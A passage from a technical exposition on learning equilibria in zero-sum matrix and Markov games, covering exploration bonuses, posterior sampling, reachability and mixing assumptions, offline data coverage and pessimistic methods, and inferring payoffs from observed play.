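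The number of times an entry appears in an epoch is random, but here the proof can condition on it. The strategies stay fixed throughout the epoch, so the payoff noise cannot affect which actions the players choose later in that epoch. If an entry has probability $x(i)y(j)$ and the epoch has n rounds, Chernoff's bound shows that it appears at least $nx(i)y(j)/2$ times with high probability. Given the count, Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error of the average. A union over entries and epochs gives, for all of them at once, an error of order

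$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k^2s^2/\delta)}{n\,x(i)\,y(j)}},$$

where $s$ is the number of the epoch. If the expected count is too small for Chernoff's bound, the error bound exceeds the possible range and holds trivially. At this point, the proof uses a range of 0 to 1 although the paper's payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Doubling the error bound repairs this without changing the rate.

The paper's main method replaces uniform exploration with a penalty on small probabilities, proportional to $\sum_i\log(1/x(i))$ for the first player and similarly for the second. An action then becomes rare only if it looks clearly worse in the estimated game, and the margin by which it looks worse offsets the larger errors in its estimated entries. The gap is of order $k^2/\sqrt t$, up to logarithms. The table converts these results into the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of ε.

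| Method | Which strategies come within ε | Rounds, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling every entry equally | those computed at the end | k²/ε² |
| Two no-regret learners | the averages over all rounds | k/ε² |
| Estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration | those in use | k²/ε⁴ |
| Estimated equilibrium with a penalty | those in use | k⁴/ε² |

The penalty gives the better bound only when ε is below 1/k, which takes about 16 billion rounds if each player has 50 actions. Yet in simulations of two security games, with 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 actions, the penalty did better than uniform exploration and four other methods within 10 million rounds. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor $k^2$ in their bound on the gap is larger than necessary.

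A learner can also do without deliberate exploration, at least when it controls both players. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study a learner that first observes every entry of the payoff matrix once. In each later round, it draws a random payoff matrix from a distribution fitted to the data so far and plays an equilibrium of that matrix. Rarely observed entries vary more from draw to draw, which is enough to keep the learner sampling the entries that matter.

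If the noise is normally distributed and the game has a unique equilibrium, the expected sum of the gaps over T rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, or $\log T$ if the equilibrium is pure. When the equilibrium is uniform over d actions for each player, the coefficient of $\sqrt T$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log d}$ for a fixed noise level. When T is large, the average gap therefore falls below ε after on the order of $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, regardless of the number of other actions, so the AB initial observations do not have to be repeated $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.

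These rates hold for a fixed game as T grows, and the remaining constants depend on the unknown matrix, so they do not give a sample size that works for every game with A and B actions. Control of both players also matters. Abe and colleagues cite earlier work in which an opponent keeps this kind of learner from ever discovering the payoffs it needs, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

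## Learning while the players' strategies change

In a game with several states, an opponent can prevent a learner from seeing the payoffs in some states by steering play away from them. The run lengths for a single trajectory did not account for this, because they were based on the assumption that both players' strategies stay fixed.

When the players revise their strategies during the run, each new pair of strategies has its own long-run distribution, and play may never stay with one pair long enough to approach that distribution. The counts also depend on earlier estimates. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A learner who tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average abandons the better action with probability 0.4. The count of that action then stays at 1, no matter how long the run is.

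*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) describes games in which the opponent can lock the learner in a bad state. For example, the learner might earn 1/2 per step in a safe state with one untried action. If that action leads to a state where the opponent can hold play forever at a payoff of 0, a learner who tries it once loses 1/2 at every remaining step. But a learner who never tries it would also lose 1/2 per step in a game where the same action leads to a payoff of 1 forever.

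The accuracy bounds hold for all counts at once, so they already allow for such choices. Coverage needs a new argument, which can rely either on regular restarts or on an assumption about which states play can always reach.

### Exploration bonuses in games with episodes

If play restarts from the same state $s_1$ every H steps, no trap lasts longer than one episode. The learner still has to decide which states to visit within each episode, usually by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely visited triples.

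Take the payoffs as known and between 0 and 1, and let $N_h(s,a,b)$ be the number of earlier episodes in which the triple occurred at step $h$. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step and computes an upper and a lower estimate for every triple:

$$\overline Q_h=\min\{H,\;r+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta_h\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{0,\;r+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta_h\}.$$

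For a triple with no visits, the estimates are H and 0. Otherwise the bonus is

$$\beta_h(s,a,b)=H\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N_h(s,a,b)}},\qquad \ell=S\log2+\log\frac{SABHK}{\delta}.$$

This is the row-based bound on $(\hat P-P)V$ for functions $V$ with values between 0 and H, so it also covers functions that the learner computes from the same data. It includes a union bound over the K possible counts.

In each state, the upper estimates form one matrix and the lower estimates another. The first player tries to do well in the upper matrix and the second in the lower one, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed and a Nash equilibrium may be hard to compute. The learner instead uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which it can compute with a linear program. This is a probability distribution π over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain on average by committing to one fixed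 action. During learning, the learner draws both players' actions together from π and sets $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of the upper and lower matrices under π, respectively.

These numbers bracket what the players can achieve. Let ν be the second player's part of π, and suppose that $\overline V_{h+1}$ is at least what a best response to ν earns from the next step on. Since the bonus covers the estimation error, $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ is at least what the first player can earn against ν from $(s,a,b)$ on. A best response in state $s$ therefore earns at most the maximum over $a$ of the average of $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ with $b$ drawn from ν, which is at most $\overline V_h(s)$ by the definition of π. The same argument applies to the lower estimate and the first player's part of π. At the start state, $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ is therefore at least the sum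 of the two players' possible gains.

### Adding up the bonuses

Let $w_h=\overline V_h-\underline V_h$ be the width at step $h$. For a triple with at least one visit,

$$\overline Q_h-\underline Q_h\;\le\;\hat P_hw_{h+1}+2\beta_h\;\le\;P_hw_{h+1}+3\beta_h .$$

The width at $s_1$ is therefore at most three times the expected sum of the bonuses encountered during the episode. Over $K$ episodes, the actual sum differs from its expectation by a martingale term of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors. This term is small compared with the sum itself.

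The sum of the bonuses follows from a pigeonhole argument. If a triple occurs $n$ times at a given step, its successive visits find the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-1$. Counting the first visit as 1, these visits contribute at most

$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac1{\sqrt i}\;\le\;1+2\sqrt n .$$

At each step of the episode, the visits to the SAB triples add up to K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is at most $\sqrt{SAB\,K}$. Over all H steps,

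$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H\frac1{\sqrt{\max\{1,N_h\}}}\;\le\;HSAB+2H\sqrt{SAB\,K}.$$

Play can't keep meeting rarely visited triples, because there are only SAB of them per step and each visit makes one of them less rare. Multiplying the main term by $3H\sqrt{\ell/2}$ and dividing by K bounds the average width by $3\sqrt2\,H^2\sqrt{SAB\,\ell/K}$. It is at most ε when

$$K\ge\frac{18\,H^4SAB\,\ell}{\varepsilon^2},$$

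apart from the smaller terms. At least one episode has a width no larger than the average. The learner knows which one, because it computes the widths, and returns the two players' separate parts of π from that episode. It can also stop early, as soon as a width falls below ε.

With 10 states, four actions per player, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 1.1 billion episodes.

The minimum occupancy does not appear because each triple enters the sum in proportion to how often play visits it. Uneven visits make the sum smaller. With 160 triples and 10,000 episodes, the square-root terms for one step add up to about 2,530 if the visits are evenly spread, but only 200 if they all go to one triple. A triple that play never reaches adds nothing to the sum. Its estimate stays wide, but this does no harm if no strategy can reach the triple from $s_1$ with much probability. Because such estimates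 can stay wide, the guarantee covers only play from the start state.

In the earlier example of ten states in a row, a ten-step episode under uniform play reaches the tenth state with probability $16^{-9}$, or about one in 70 billion. With bonuses, the learner needs only a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, B and H, because the players keep moving towards the far end of the row while the estimate there is wide.

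### The rate H³SAB/ε², with and without a model

Two refinements improve the simple bound. The first removes the S inside ℓ by splitting $\overline V$ into the true game value, which is fixed, and a remainder that shrinks with the widths. The remainder adds terms that fall as $1/N$. Their sum grows only logarithmically with K, so they don't affect the coefficient of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The second refinement uses the variance argument with Bernstein's inequality to save a factor of H in the number of episodes.

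The resulting rate is $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin, who used a model-based method in 2021. Each episode has $H$ transitions, so the total is $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, the same order as the number of simulator draws in the plug-in method. Having to reach each state by playing therefore does not increase the rate, although the simulator's guarantee covers every state and this one covers only $s_1$. For the game in the example, the rate without constants is 160,000 episodes. The simple bound is nearly 7,000 times larger because of its extra factor of $H$, the constant 18 and the factor $\ell$, which is about 38.

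Feng and colleagues reach the same rate without estimating the transitions. Their method is a form of Q-learning, as is Nash Q-learning, an earlier method whose bound grew as $H^5$. In Q-learning, early updates use poor estimates of later values. To avoid the errors from those estimates, the standard update uses only about the latest 1/H of a triple's visits, which multiplies the sampling error by $\sqrt H$.

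The new method splits the next step's value into a reference value and a correction. The reference is almost fixed, so the method can use every visit to estimate its average. It still has to estimate the correction from recent visits, but the correction is small. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the correction's range is at most $\sqrt H$, a fraction $1/H$ of the visits is enough to estimate it as accurately as all the visits would estimate a function with range $H$.

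For a single decision maker, the best reference is simply the latest upper estimate, which never rises. In a game it can rise. Suppose that the upper and lower matrices in one state are

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One coarse correlated equilibrium is for both players to choose action 2, which gives an upper value of 2 and a lower value of 0. If more data then raises the bottom right lower estimate from 0 to 1.5, action 1 becomes always better for the second player, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose action 1. The upper value rises to 3 and the width grows from 2 to 3, although no estimate has become less accurate. To handle this, Feng and colleagues store the pair of upper and lower values with the smallest width so far for each state and step, and use it as the reference.

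Their rate matches the lower bound in H, S and ε but still contains AB. Nash V-learning's rate avoids AB but has a higher power of H. The paper's survey of related work once misprints the model-based rate, with ε in place of $\varepsilon^2$.

### Sampling a game instead of adding a bonus

A learner can also explore by acting on a random guess about the game. In Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, the players start from a prior distribution over the unknown payoffs and transitions and update it after each episode. Each player then independently draws a game from the updated distribution, computes an equilibrium of it and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium in the next episode. The sampled payoffs and transitions vary most for rarely visited triples, so no exploration bonus is necessary.

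The paper measures regret, here the total amount by which the first player's expected payoffs fall short of the game value. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected regret over K episodes is at most

$$37\,HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)} .$$

The proof uses errors of order $\sqrt{S\log(\cdot)/N}$ and the same pigeonhole sum. The transitions in this model do not depend on the step, so visits at different steps are counted together, and the sum is of order $\sqrt{SAB\,HK}$. The proof makes no assumption about mixing or reachability. For the example game, the bound on the average regret per episode falls to 1 after about 71 billion episodes, although the method did well against a fictitious-play baseline in the paper's predator-prey experiments.

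The bound holds whatever learning algorithm the opponent uses. This does not contradict the hardness result of Bai and colleagues, because their result concerns regret against the best strategy in hindsight, while this bound measures regret only against the game value. The bound is also weaker than an ε-Nash guarantee in two ways. It is an average over games drawn from the prior, so it guarantees little for an unlikely game. And when both players use the method, their average payoff can be close to the game value even if their strategies are easy to exploit.

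### Reaching every state on one unbroken trajectory

Without restarts, the learner needs some limit on how long play can stay away from a state. Wei and colleagues study games where players care about their long-run average payoff per step. Their stronger assumption is that there is a number D, a kind of diameter of the game, such that under every pair of stationary strategies, play gets from any state to any other within D steps on average. The same then holds for strategies that depend on the past.

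Their lemma on visit counts takes three steps. Fix a state and cut an interval of play into blocks of 2D steps. By Markov's inequality, each block contains a visit with probability at least 1/2, whatever happened before it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds how far the number of successful blocks falls below its mean, and a union bound covers all intervals. With probability at least 1−δ, every interval from step τ to step τ′ of a run of T steps contains at least

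$$\frac{\tau'-\tau}{8D}-\frac14-4\log\frac{T^2}{\delta}$$

visits to the state. Covering all states takes one more union bound.

With D = 100, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees at least 1,127 visits to the state over the whole run. It doesn't guarantee any visits in intervals shorter than about 98,000 steps. The 4 in front of the logarithm can be replaced by 1, because completing the square gives $n/2-\sqrt{nL}\ge n/4-L$ for $n$ blocks and $L=\log(T^2/\delta)$. This reduces the shortest useful interval to about 25,000 steps.

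The lemma covers states rather than triples, because no assumption about the transitions can guarantee that an opponent will use a particular action. It suits changing strategies because it holds for every interval, including those whose ends depend on the data. The paper's algorithm, UCSG, needs this because it works in phases, each of which ends when the count of some triple has doubled. At the start of each phase, UCSG collects all games consistent with the data, picks the one most favourable to the first player and plays that player's optimal strategy for it.

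The opponent may change strategy at every step, so the proof replaces the opponent's behaviour within a phase with a single stationary strategy. In each state, that strategy is the average of what the opponent did there. It is defined only if play visited every state during the phase, and the lemma bounds the total number of steps in phases that missed a state.

UCSG's total shortfall from the game value over T steps is of order $D^3S^5AB+DS\sqrt{ABT}$, up to logarithms. If the learner controls both players, the number of steps at which the first player's strategy guarantees more than ε below the optimal average payoff is of order

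$$D^3S^5AB+\frac{D^2S^2AB}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A longer run therefore produces an ε-optimal strategy for the first player, and a second run with the roles swapped produces one for the opponent. But with D = 100, 10 states and four actions per player, the first term is 1.6 trillion, a thousand times the second term at ε = 0.1. The second term is larger only when ε is below 0.003. The first term is so large because the proof also requires short travel times in the estimated game. To guarantee them, each estimated transition probability must be accurate to within $1/(8DS^2)$, or 1/80,000 here.

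A weaker assumption, which rules out only the trap, is that for any stationary strategy the opponent uses, the learner has a strategy that reaches any given state within D steps on average. The shortfall then grows as $(DS^2AB\,T^2)^{1/3}$. For a learner who controls both players, the corresponding number of steps is $DS^2AB/\varepsilon^3$, if the second player can also reach every state against any strategy of the first.

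### Mixing when strategies become nearly deterministic

Another approach puts a floor under the probability of each action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, assume only that there is one pair of strategies under which play can reach every state from every other and has no fixed rhythm. Let $t_b$ be the mixing time of the states under this reference pair, $\mu_b$ the long-run share of its rarest state, and $r$ the number of steps after which it can have moved play from any state to any other. If the players give each of their actions a probability of at least $f_1$ and $f_2$ respectively, the mixing time of the states is at most

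$$\frac{t_b}{(f_1f_2)^{r}\,\mu_b}.$$

This is because any such pair of strategies is a mixture that puts weight $f_1f_2$ on the reference pair. Play therefore follows the reference pair for $r$ steps in a row with probability at least $(f_1f_2)^r$.

As the floors go to zero, the bound goes to infinity, and so can the mixing time. Suppose, for example, that play switches between two states only when both players choose action 2. If each player chooses it with probability 0.1, play switches once in 100 steps on average and the mixing time is 35. If each chooses it with probability 0.01, the mixing time is 3,466. With uniform play as the reference, the lemma gives bounds of 200 and 20,000, so it has the right order in this game. The bound grows much faster when $r$ is larger. At $r=3$, halving both floors multiplies it by 64.

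This matters because equilibrium strategies often give some actions probability zero. In the method of Chen and colleagues, each player sees only the states and its own actions and payoffs, and gradually moves its strategy towards a softmax of its estimated Q values, which makes an action's probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$. The temperature τ keeps every probability positive but leaves a permanent error of order $\tau\log(\max\{A,B\})/(1-\gamma)^2$. The paper's $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate is for bringing the total error within ε of this permanent error at a fixed τ.

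The rate does not give a useful sample size for an ε-Nash pair. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, estimated values lie between −10 and 10. With four actions per player, reducing the permanent error to 1 requires a τ of about 0.007, even if the unspecified constant in that error is 1. The softmax may then make one action $e^{2773}$ times as likely as another, so the guaranteed lower bound on action probabilities is tiny.

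### Independent learners on one trajectory

More recent work controls the strategies that the players are actually using, without a permanent error. In Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, each player again observes only the states and its own actions and payoffs. The assumption is essentially the stronger one of Wei, Hong and Lu: under every pair of stationary strategies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most L. With probability at least 1−δ, the sum of the two players' possible gains is, at every step $t$ and from every starting state, at most of order

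$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,t^{1/4}},$$

up to logarithms. The algorithm does not need to know L.

The main difficulty is that play visits states at different rates. If the value estimates changed at every step, the matrix game in a rarely visited state could change many times before the players returned to it. The algorithm therefore divides the run into covers, each ending once play has visited every state. Within a cover, the players update their strategies but not the value estimates that define the matrix games. The assumption limits the length of a cover to order L+1, up to logarithmic factors, even as the strategies approach an equilibrium in which some actions have probability zero.

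Solving for $t$ gives a sample size of order $(A+B)^4(L+1)/((1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^4)$. The best earlier bound of this kind, by Cai and co-authors in 2023, grew slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^9$. According to Zhang's comparison, two other methods, one of them a 2024 successor to the softmax method, need order $1/\varepsilon^8$ steps and guarantee only their final strategies. The $1/\varepsilon^4$ growth results from the players' limited information, since players who see only their own payoffs cannot do better even in a matrix game. The other factors are also large. With four actions per player, L = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 410 trillion steps before constants. A learner who controls both players and sees both actions would do better with the plug-in method or exploration bonuses.

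*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies a special class of games with any number of players. Each player has a local state that depends only on that player's actions, but the payoffs depend on everyone's states and actions. The paper assumes that, under any stationary strategy, one step multiplies the distance between two distributions of a player's local state by at most 1−κ.

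While the strategies keep changing, play has no single long-run distribution. The proof therefore compares actual play over the last $m$ steps with a hypothetical run in which the strategies stay fixed from the start of those steps. If the joint strategy changes by at most $v$ per step in total variation distance, the distributions of the two runs differ by at most about $m^2v/2$, while the fixed-strategy run comes within about $(1-\kappa)^m$ of its own long-run distribution. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the second error falls below 0.001 after 66 steps. The first error is then equally small only if the strategies change by less than about one part in two million per step, so learning on an unbroken trajectory requires small updates.

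Etesami proves that each player's average regret over $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$, measured against any fixed strategy that keeps the long-run share of each local state and action above a floor $f$. In general, this leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. But when two players have opposed payoffs, their averaged shares form an approximate Nash equilibrium among strategies that respect the floor. This is because the long-run payoff is linear in each player's long-run shares, so the two regrets add up to the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from the averaged shares, as in a matrix game.

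The constants depend on the size of each player's own state space. Ten players with five local states each have almost 10 million joint states, but no player has to visit more than five. But the theorem applies only when $T \ge 256\,S^3A\,C^4/f^4$, where S and A are now the numbers of one player's local states and actions, and C is the expected time to visit all the local states. With S = 5, A = 4, C = 50 and f = 0.01, the minimum is $8\times10^{19}$ steps.

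### What each assumption guarantees

A bound on hitting times does not imply mixing. A game that cycles through ten states in a fixed order never mixes, but it reaches every state within ten steps whatever strategies the players use. Mixing under one pair of strategies also does not imply a bound on hitting times under all pairs. A game that switches states only when both players choose action 2 mixes quickly if they choose actions uniformly at random, but either player can prevent every switch by never choosing action 2.

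| Assumption | What it guarantees about visits | A game in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing under one fixed pair of strategies | at least $T\mu_{\min}/4$ to every triple on a long enough run, while the strategies stay fixed | ten states in a fixed cycle |
| One mixing pair, with a floor under every action's probability | a positive long-run share for every triple, which can vanish as the floors do | ten states in a fixed cycle |
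| Contraction of each local chain under every strategy | with a floor $f$, a steady share for each of a player's own states and actions | a player can stay in its local state at will |
| Expected hitting time at most D under all strategies | about 1/(8D) of the steps in any long interval to every state, but nothing for triples | the first player alone decides whether to stay or switch |
| The learner can reach any state within D steps on average, whatever the opponent does | none, unless the learner heads for the state | play switches only if both players choose action 2 |
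| A restart every H steps | K visits to the start state and no minimum for any other | a trap state on a run that nobody can restart |

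## Working from a fixed record of past play

A learner who can keep playing uses bonuses to return to the triples it knows least about. Bonuses would harm a learner who has only a record of other people's games, because they make poorly known triples look attractive and the learner cannot gather more data on them. It needs strategies that the recorded transitions support, and a way to tell when the record is too sparse to support any.

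### Which triples the record must contain

With a single decision maker, it is enough for the record to cover what an optimal strategy does. The learner can assume the worst about every action it has not seen, and the optimal strategy still looks good because the record contains it. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that this fails with two players. They compare two one-shot games, with the first player choosing the row and receiving the entry:

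$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5\\1&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose action 1 in $M_1$ and action 2 in $M_2$. Suppose the record has unlimited data on every entry except the bottom left one, on which it has none. The record then contains the equilibrium actions of both games, but it would be the same whichever game produced it. For any pair of strategies the learner returns, the amounts the two players could gain by changing strategy add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games. If each player instead chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the total is exactly 0.25 in both games, so no other pair of strategies has a smaller worst-case total.

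The missing entry matters because one player (the first in $M_1$, the second in $M_2$) can reach it by deviating alone from the equilibrium. A record of $M_1$ that lacks only the bottom right entry is enough to identify an equilibrium, since both players would have to deviate to reach that entry. Action 1 for both is an equilibrium whatever its value.

Cui and Du's condition, unilateral concentration, requires the record to cover every triple of a state and the two players' actions that can occur when one player follows an equilibrium strategy and the other does anything. They prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough for all games. A particular record may still be enough without meeting the condition. For example, if the equilibrium gives the first player the maximum possible reward, that player cannot do better through any triple missing from the record.

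How much data the record must contain depends on the equilibrium. In a one-state game with 50 actions per player and a pure equilibrium, the record must cover the equilibrium's row and column of the payoff matrix, which is 99 of the 2,500 entries. If both equilibrium strategies use every action, it must cover all 2,500. In a game with several states, it must also include data from every state that play can reach when one player deviates from the equilibrium.

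### A pessimistic game for each player

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, turn this condition into a method for discounted games. They assume a record of $n$ independent transitions, each consisting of a triple drawn from a fixed distribution $d_b$ and a next state drawn from that triple's true transition probabilities. As explained earlier, conditioning on the visit counts is valid for such a record. If the record comes from one long run, or from players who react to the past, the earlier arguments about random counts and mixing are needed first.

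The method has five steps.

1. Count the visits N(s, a, b) and estimate $\hat P$ by the observed fractions of next states. Payoffs are deterministic and need no averaging.
2. For any current guess $V$ at the values of the states, give each triple the penalty
$$\beta=\min\left\{\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ell\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V)}{N(s,a,b)}},\ \frac{2c\,\ell}{(1-\gamma)N(s,a,b)}\right\},\ \frac1{1-\gamma}\right\}+\frac4n,\qquad \ell=\log\frac n\delta .$$
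Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V)$ is the variance of $V$ at the next state under $\hat P$, and $c$ is a constant.
3. For the first player, start from $V=0$ and apply Shapley's operator repeatedly, with matrix entries $\max\{r+\gamma\hat PV-\beta,\,0\}$. Call the resulting values $\underline V$.
4. For the second player, start from $V=1/(1-\gamma)$ and use the entries $\min\{r+\gamma\hat PV+\beta,\,1/(1-\gamma)\}$. Call the resulting values $\overline V$.
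5. Return the first player's strategy from step 3 and the second player's from step 4.

Both calculations are pessimistic, since the second player wants a low payoff. A triple with no visits is valued at 0 in the first game and at $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the second. The penalised operators still shrink distances by a factor of γ, so the method converges quickly. With a million transitions and γ = 0.9, it runs 153 rounds for each player.

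The next table shows the penalty for a million transitions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, a variance of 1 and $c=1$. Before the penalty, the triple's estimated entry is 5, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 10.

| Visits | Penalty | Entry in the first player's game | Entry in the second player's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 4.66 | 5.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 4.987 | 5.013 |

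Ten visits are no more useful than none. The penalty falls as $1/N$ up to about 6,700 visits, and as $1/\sqrt N$ after that. The paper requires only that $c$ be sufficiently large, so these numbers illustrate how the penalty behaves and are not safe values to use.

### Testing a record before trusting it

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $\underline V$ is at most what the first player's returned strategy guarantees, and $\overline V$ is at least the most the first player can earn against the second player's returned strategy. As with exploration bonuses, the difference $\overline V-\underline V$ at the start state therefore bounds the sum of what the two players could gain by changing strategies. The learner can compute this difference without knowing the equilibrium or how well the record covers it. If the difference is below ε, the record is good enough for accuracy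 ε.

This test needs a penalty with known constants. The row-based bound from the plug-in method supplies one:

$$\beta=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{S\log2+\log(SAB/\delta)}{2N(s,a,b)}} .$$

With 10 states, four actions per player, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, β equals 7.8, 0.78 and 0.078 at the three counts in the table. Like the exploration bonus, it also allows for values being computed from the same data. With this β, each entry in the first player's game is at most $r+\gamma P\underline V$, the entry that the true transitions would give. So the returned strategy earns at least $\underline V$ in the true game, by the same step-by-step argument as in Shapley's theorem. The same reasoning works for the second player.

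The test works correctly on Cui and Du's example. Setting the missing entry to 0 produces $M_1$, so the first player chooses action 1 and can count on 0.25. Setting it to 1 produces $M_2$, so the second player chooses action 2 and concedes at most 0.75. The difference is 0.5, and more data on the other three entries will never reduce it. The amounts the players could actually gain by switching strategies also add up to 0.5 in both games, twice the total when both players choose their actions by flipping fair coins. Each player guards against a different value of the missing entry, and only one of those values can be true. Pessimism is therefore not the best way to handle a missing entry, although it correctly measures the players' total possible gain here.

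### How many transitions are enough

To predict the accuracy in advance, one needs to measure how well the record covers the relevant triples. Let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ be the discounted share of time that play spends on a triple, which is $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t$ times the probability that the triple occurs at step $t$. Let $d(s,a,b)$ be the largest such share when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. The coverage coefficient of Yan and colleagues is

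$$C=\max_{s,a,b}\frac{\min\{d(s,a,b),\,1/(S(A+B))\}}{d_b(s,a,b)} .$$

It is infinite if the record's distribution misses a triple that a lone deviator can reach. For γ of at least 1/2 and any ε up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the possible gains from the given starting distribution sum to at most ε with probability at least 1−δ if

$$n\ge \frac{c'\,C\,S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\log\frac n\delta ,$$

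where $c'$ is another unspecified constant. (The inequalities in the paper's Theorem 1 hold for every pair of strategies, because they have ε on the wrong side. Its Theorem 3 has the real guarantee.) A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors for γ of at least 2/3 and for nearly the whole range of ε.

The formula is easier to use when rewritten for one triple. It holds exactly when every triple's expected count satisfies

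$$n\,d_b(s,a,b)\ge\frac{c'\log(n/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1,\;S(A+B)\,d(s,a,b)\}.$$

So a triple that one player can often reach by deviating alone needs about as many visits in the record as it would need samples from a simulator, which is 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A triple that is harder to reach this way needs proportionally fewer visits, and one that can be reached only if both players deviate needs none.

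The factor A+B does not guarantee a saving, because $C$ can offset it. If the record covers all triples equally, $C$ can be as large as AB/(A+B), and the total is again of order SAB. A record that concentrates on the relevant triples needs less data. In the one-state game with 50 actions per player and a pure equilibrium, a record spread evenly over the 99 relevant entries needs about a twenty-fifth as much data as a uniform record.

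The proof explains why only these triples count. Let $\mu^*$ be the first player's equilibrium strategy, and let $\nu_0$ be the reply that hurts it most in the first player's pessimistic game. The shortfall of the returned strategy from the game value is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a,b}d^{\mu^*,\nu_0}(s,a,b)\,\beta(s,a,b).$$

Penalties elsewhere have no effect. Since $\nu_0$ can be pure, the sum has at most $SA$ nonzero terms, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a factor of $SA$. The same argument for the second player gives a factor of $SB$. Cui and Du's analysis sums over all pairs of actions, so their bound for games with $H$ steps is of order $C^*SAB\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C^*$ is the coefficient without the cap of $1/(S(A+B))$. The bound holds once the record has at least about $C^*SAB\,H^4$ episodes.

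Nobody can compute $C$ or $C^*$ from the record, because both depend on the unknown equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, avoid this problem in a different class of games by requiring the record to cover deviations by a single player from a known reference strategy. They also subtract from each player's payoff $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's strategy and the reference.

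*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same KL regularisation to zero-sum Markov games. Its method needs no pessimistic penalty, and the error falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. This error is measured in the regularised game, and the method still requires Cui and Du's coverage condition. If the reference strategies are uniform, the players' possible gains from deviating can be larger in the original game by up to $H\log(AB)/\eta$. For $H=10$ and four actions per player, keeping this difference below 1 requires an $\eta$ of at least 28, but raising $\eta$ also weakens the regularisation that makes the faster rate possible.

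### Records that show actions but no payoffs

Some records contain states and actions but not what the players earned. The learner then has to infer payoffs from behaviour, which requires a model of how the players choose. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume an entropy-regularised equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions without always choosing the best. In a one-state game with payoff matrix $M$, the first player's probabilities satisfy

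$$M(a,\nu)-M(1,\nu)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}\qquad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $M(a,\nu)$ is the average payoff of $a$ against the opponent's mix and η measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. The second player's probabilities satisfy the same kind of equation with the sign reversed. How often a player prefers one action to another thus reveals the difference between their average payoffs.

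That makes A+B−2 equations for AB unknown entries, which is too few even in a 2-by-2 game. Suppose that η = 1, the first player chooses action 1 in 60% of rounds and the second in 50%. Both of these matrices explain the record, up to rounding:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.405&0.405\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.905&0.505\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first player's Nash equilibrium strategy is to choose action 1 all the time in the first game and 60% of the time in the second.

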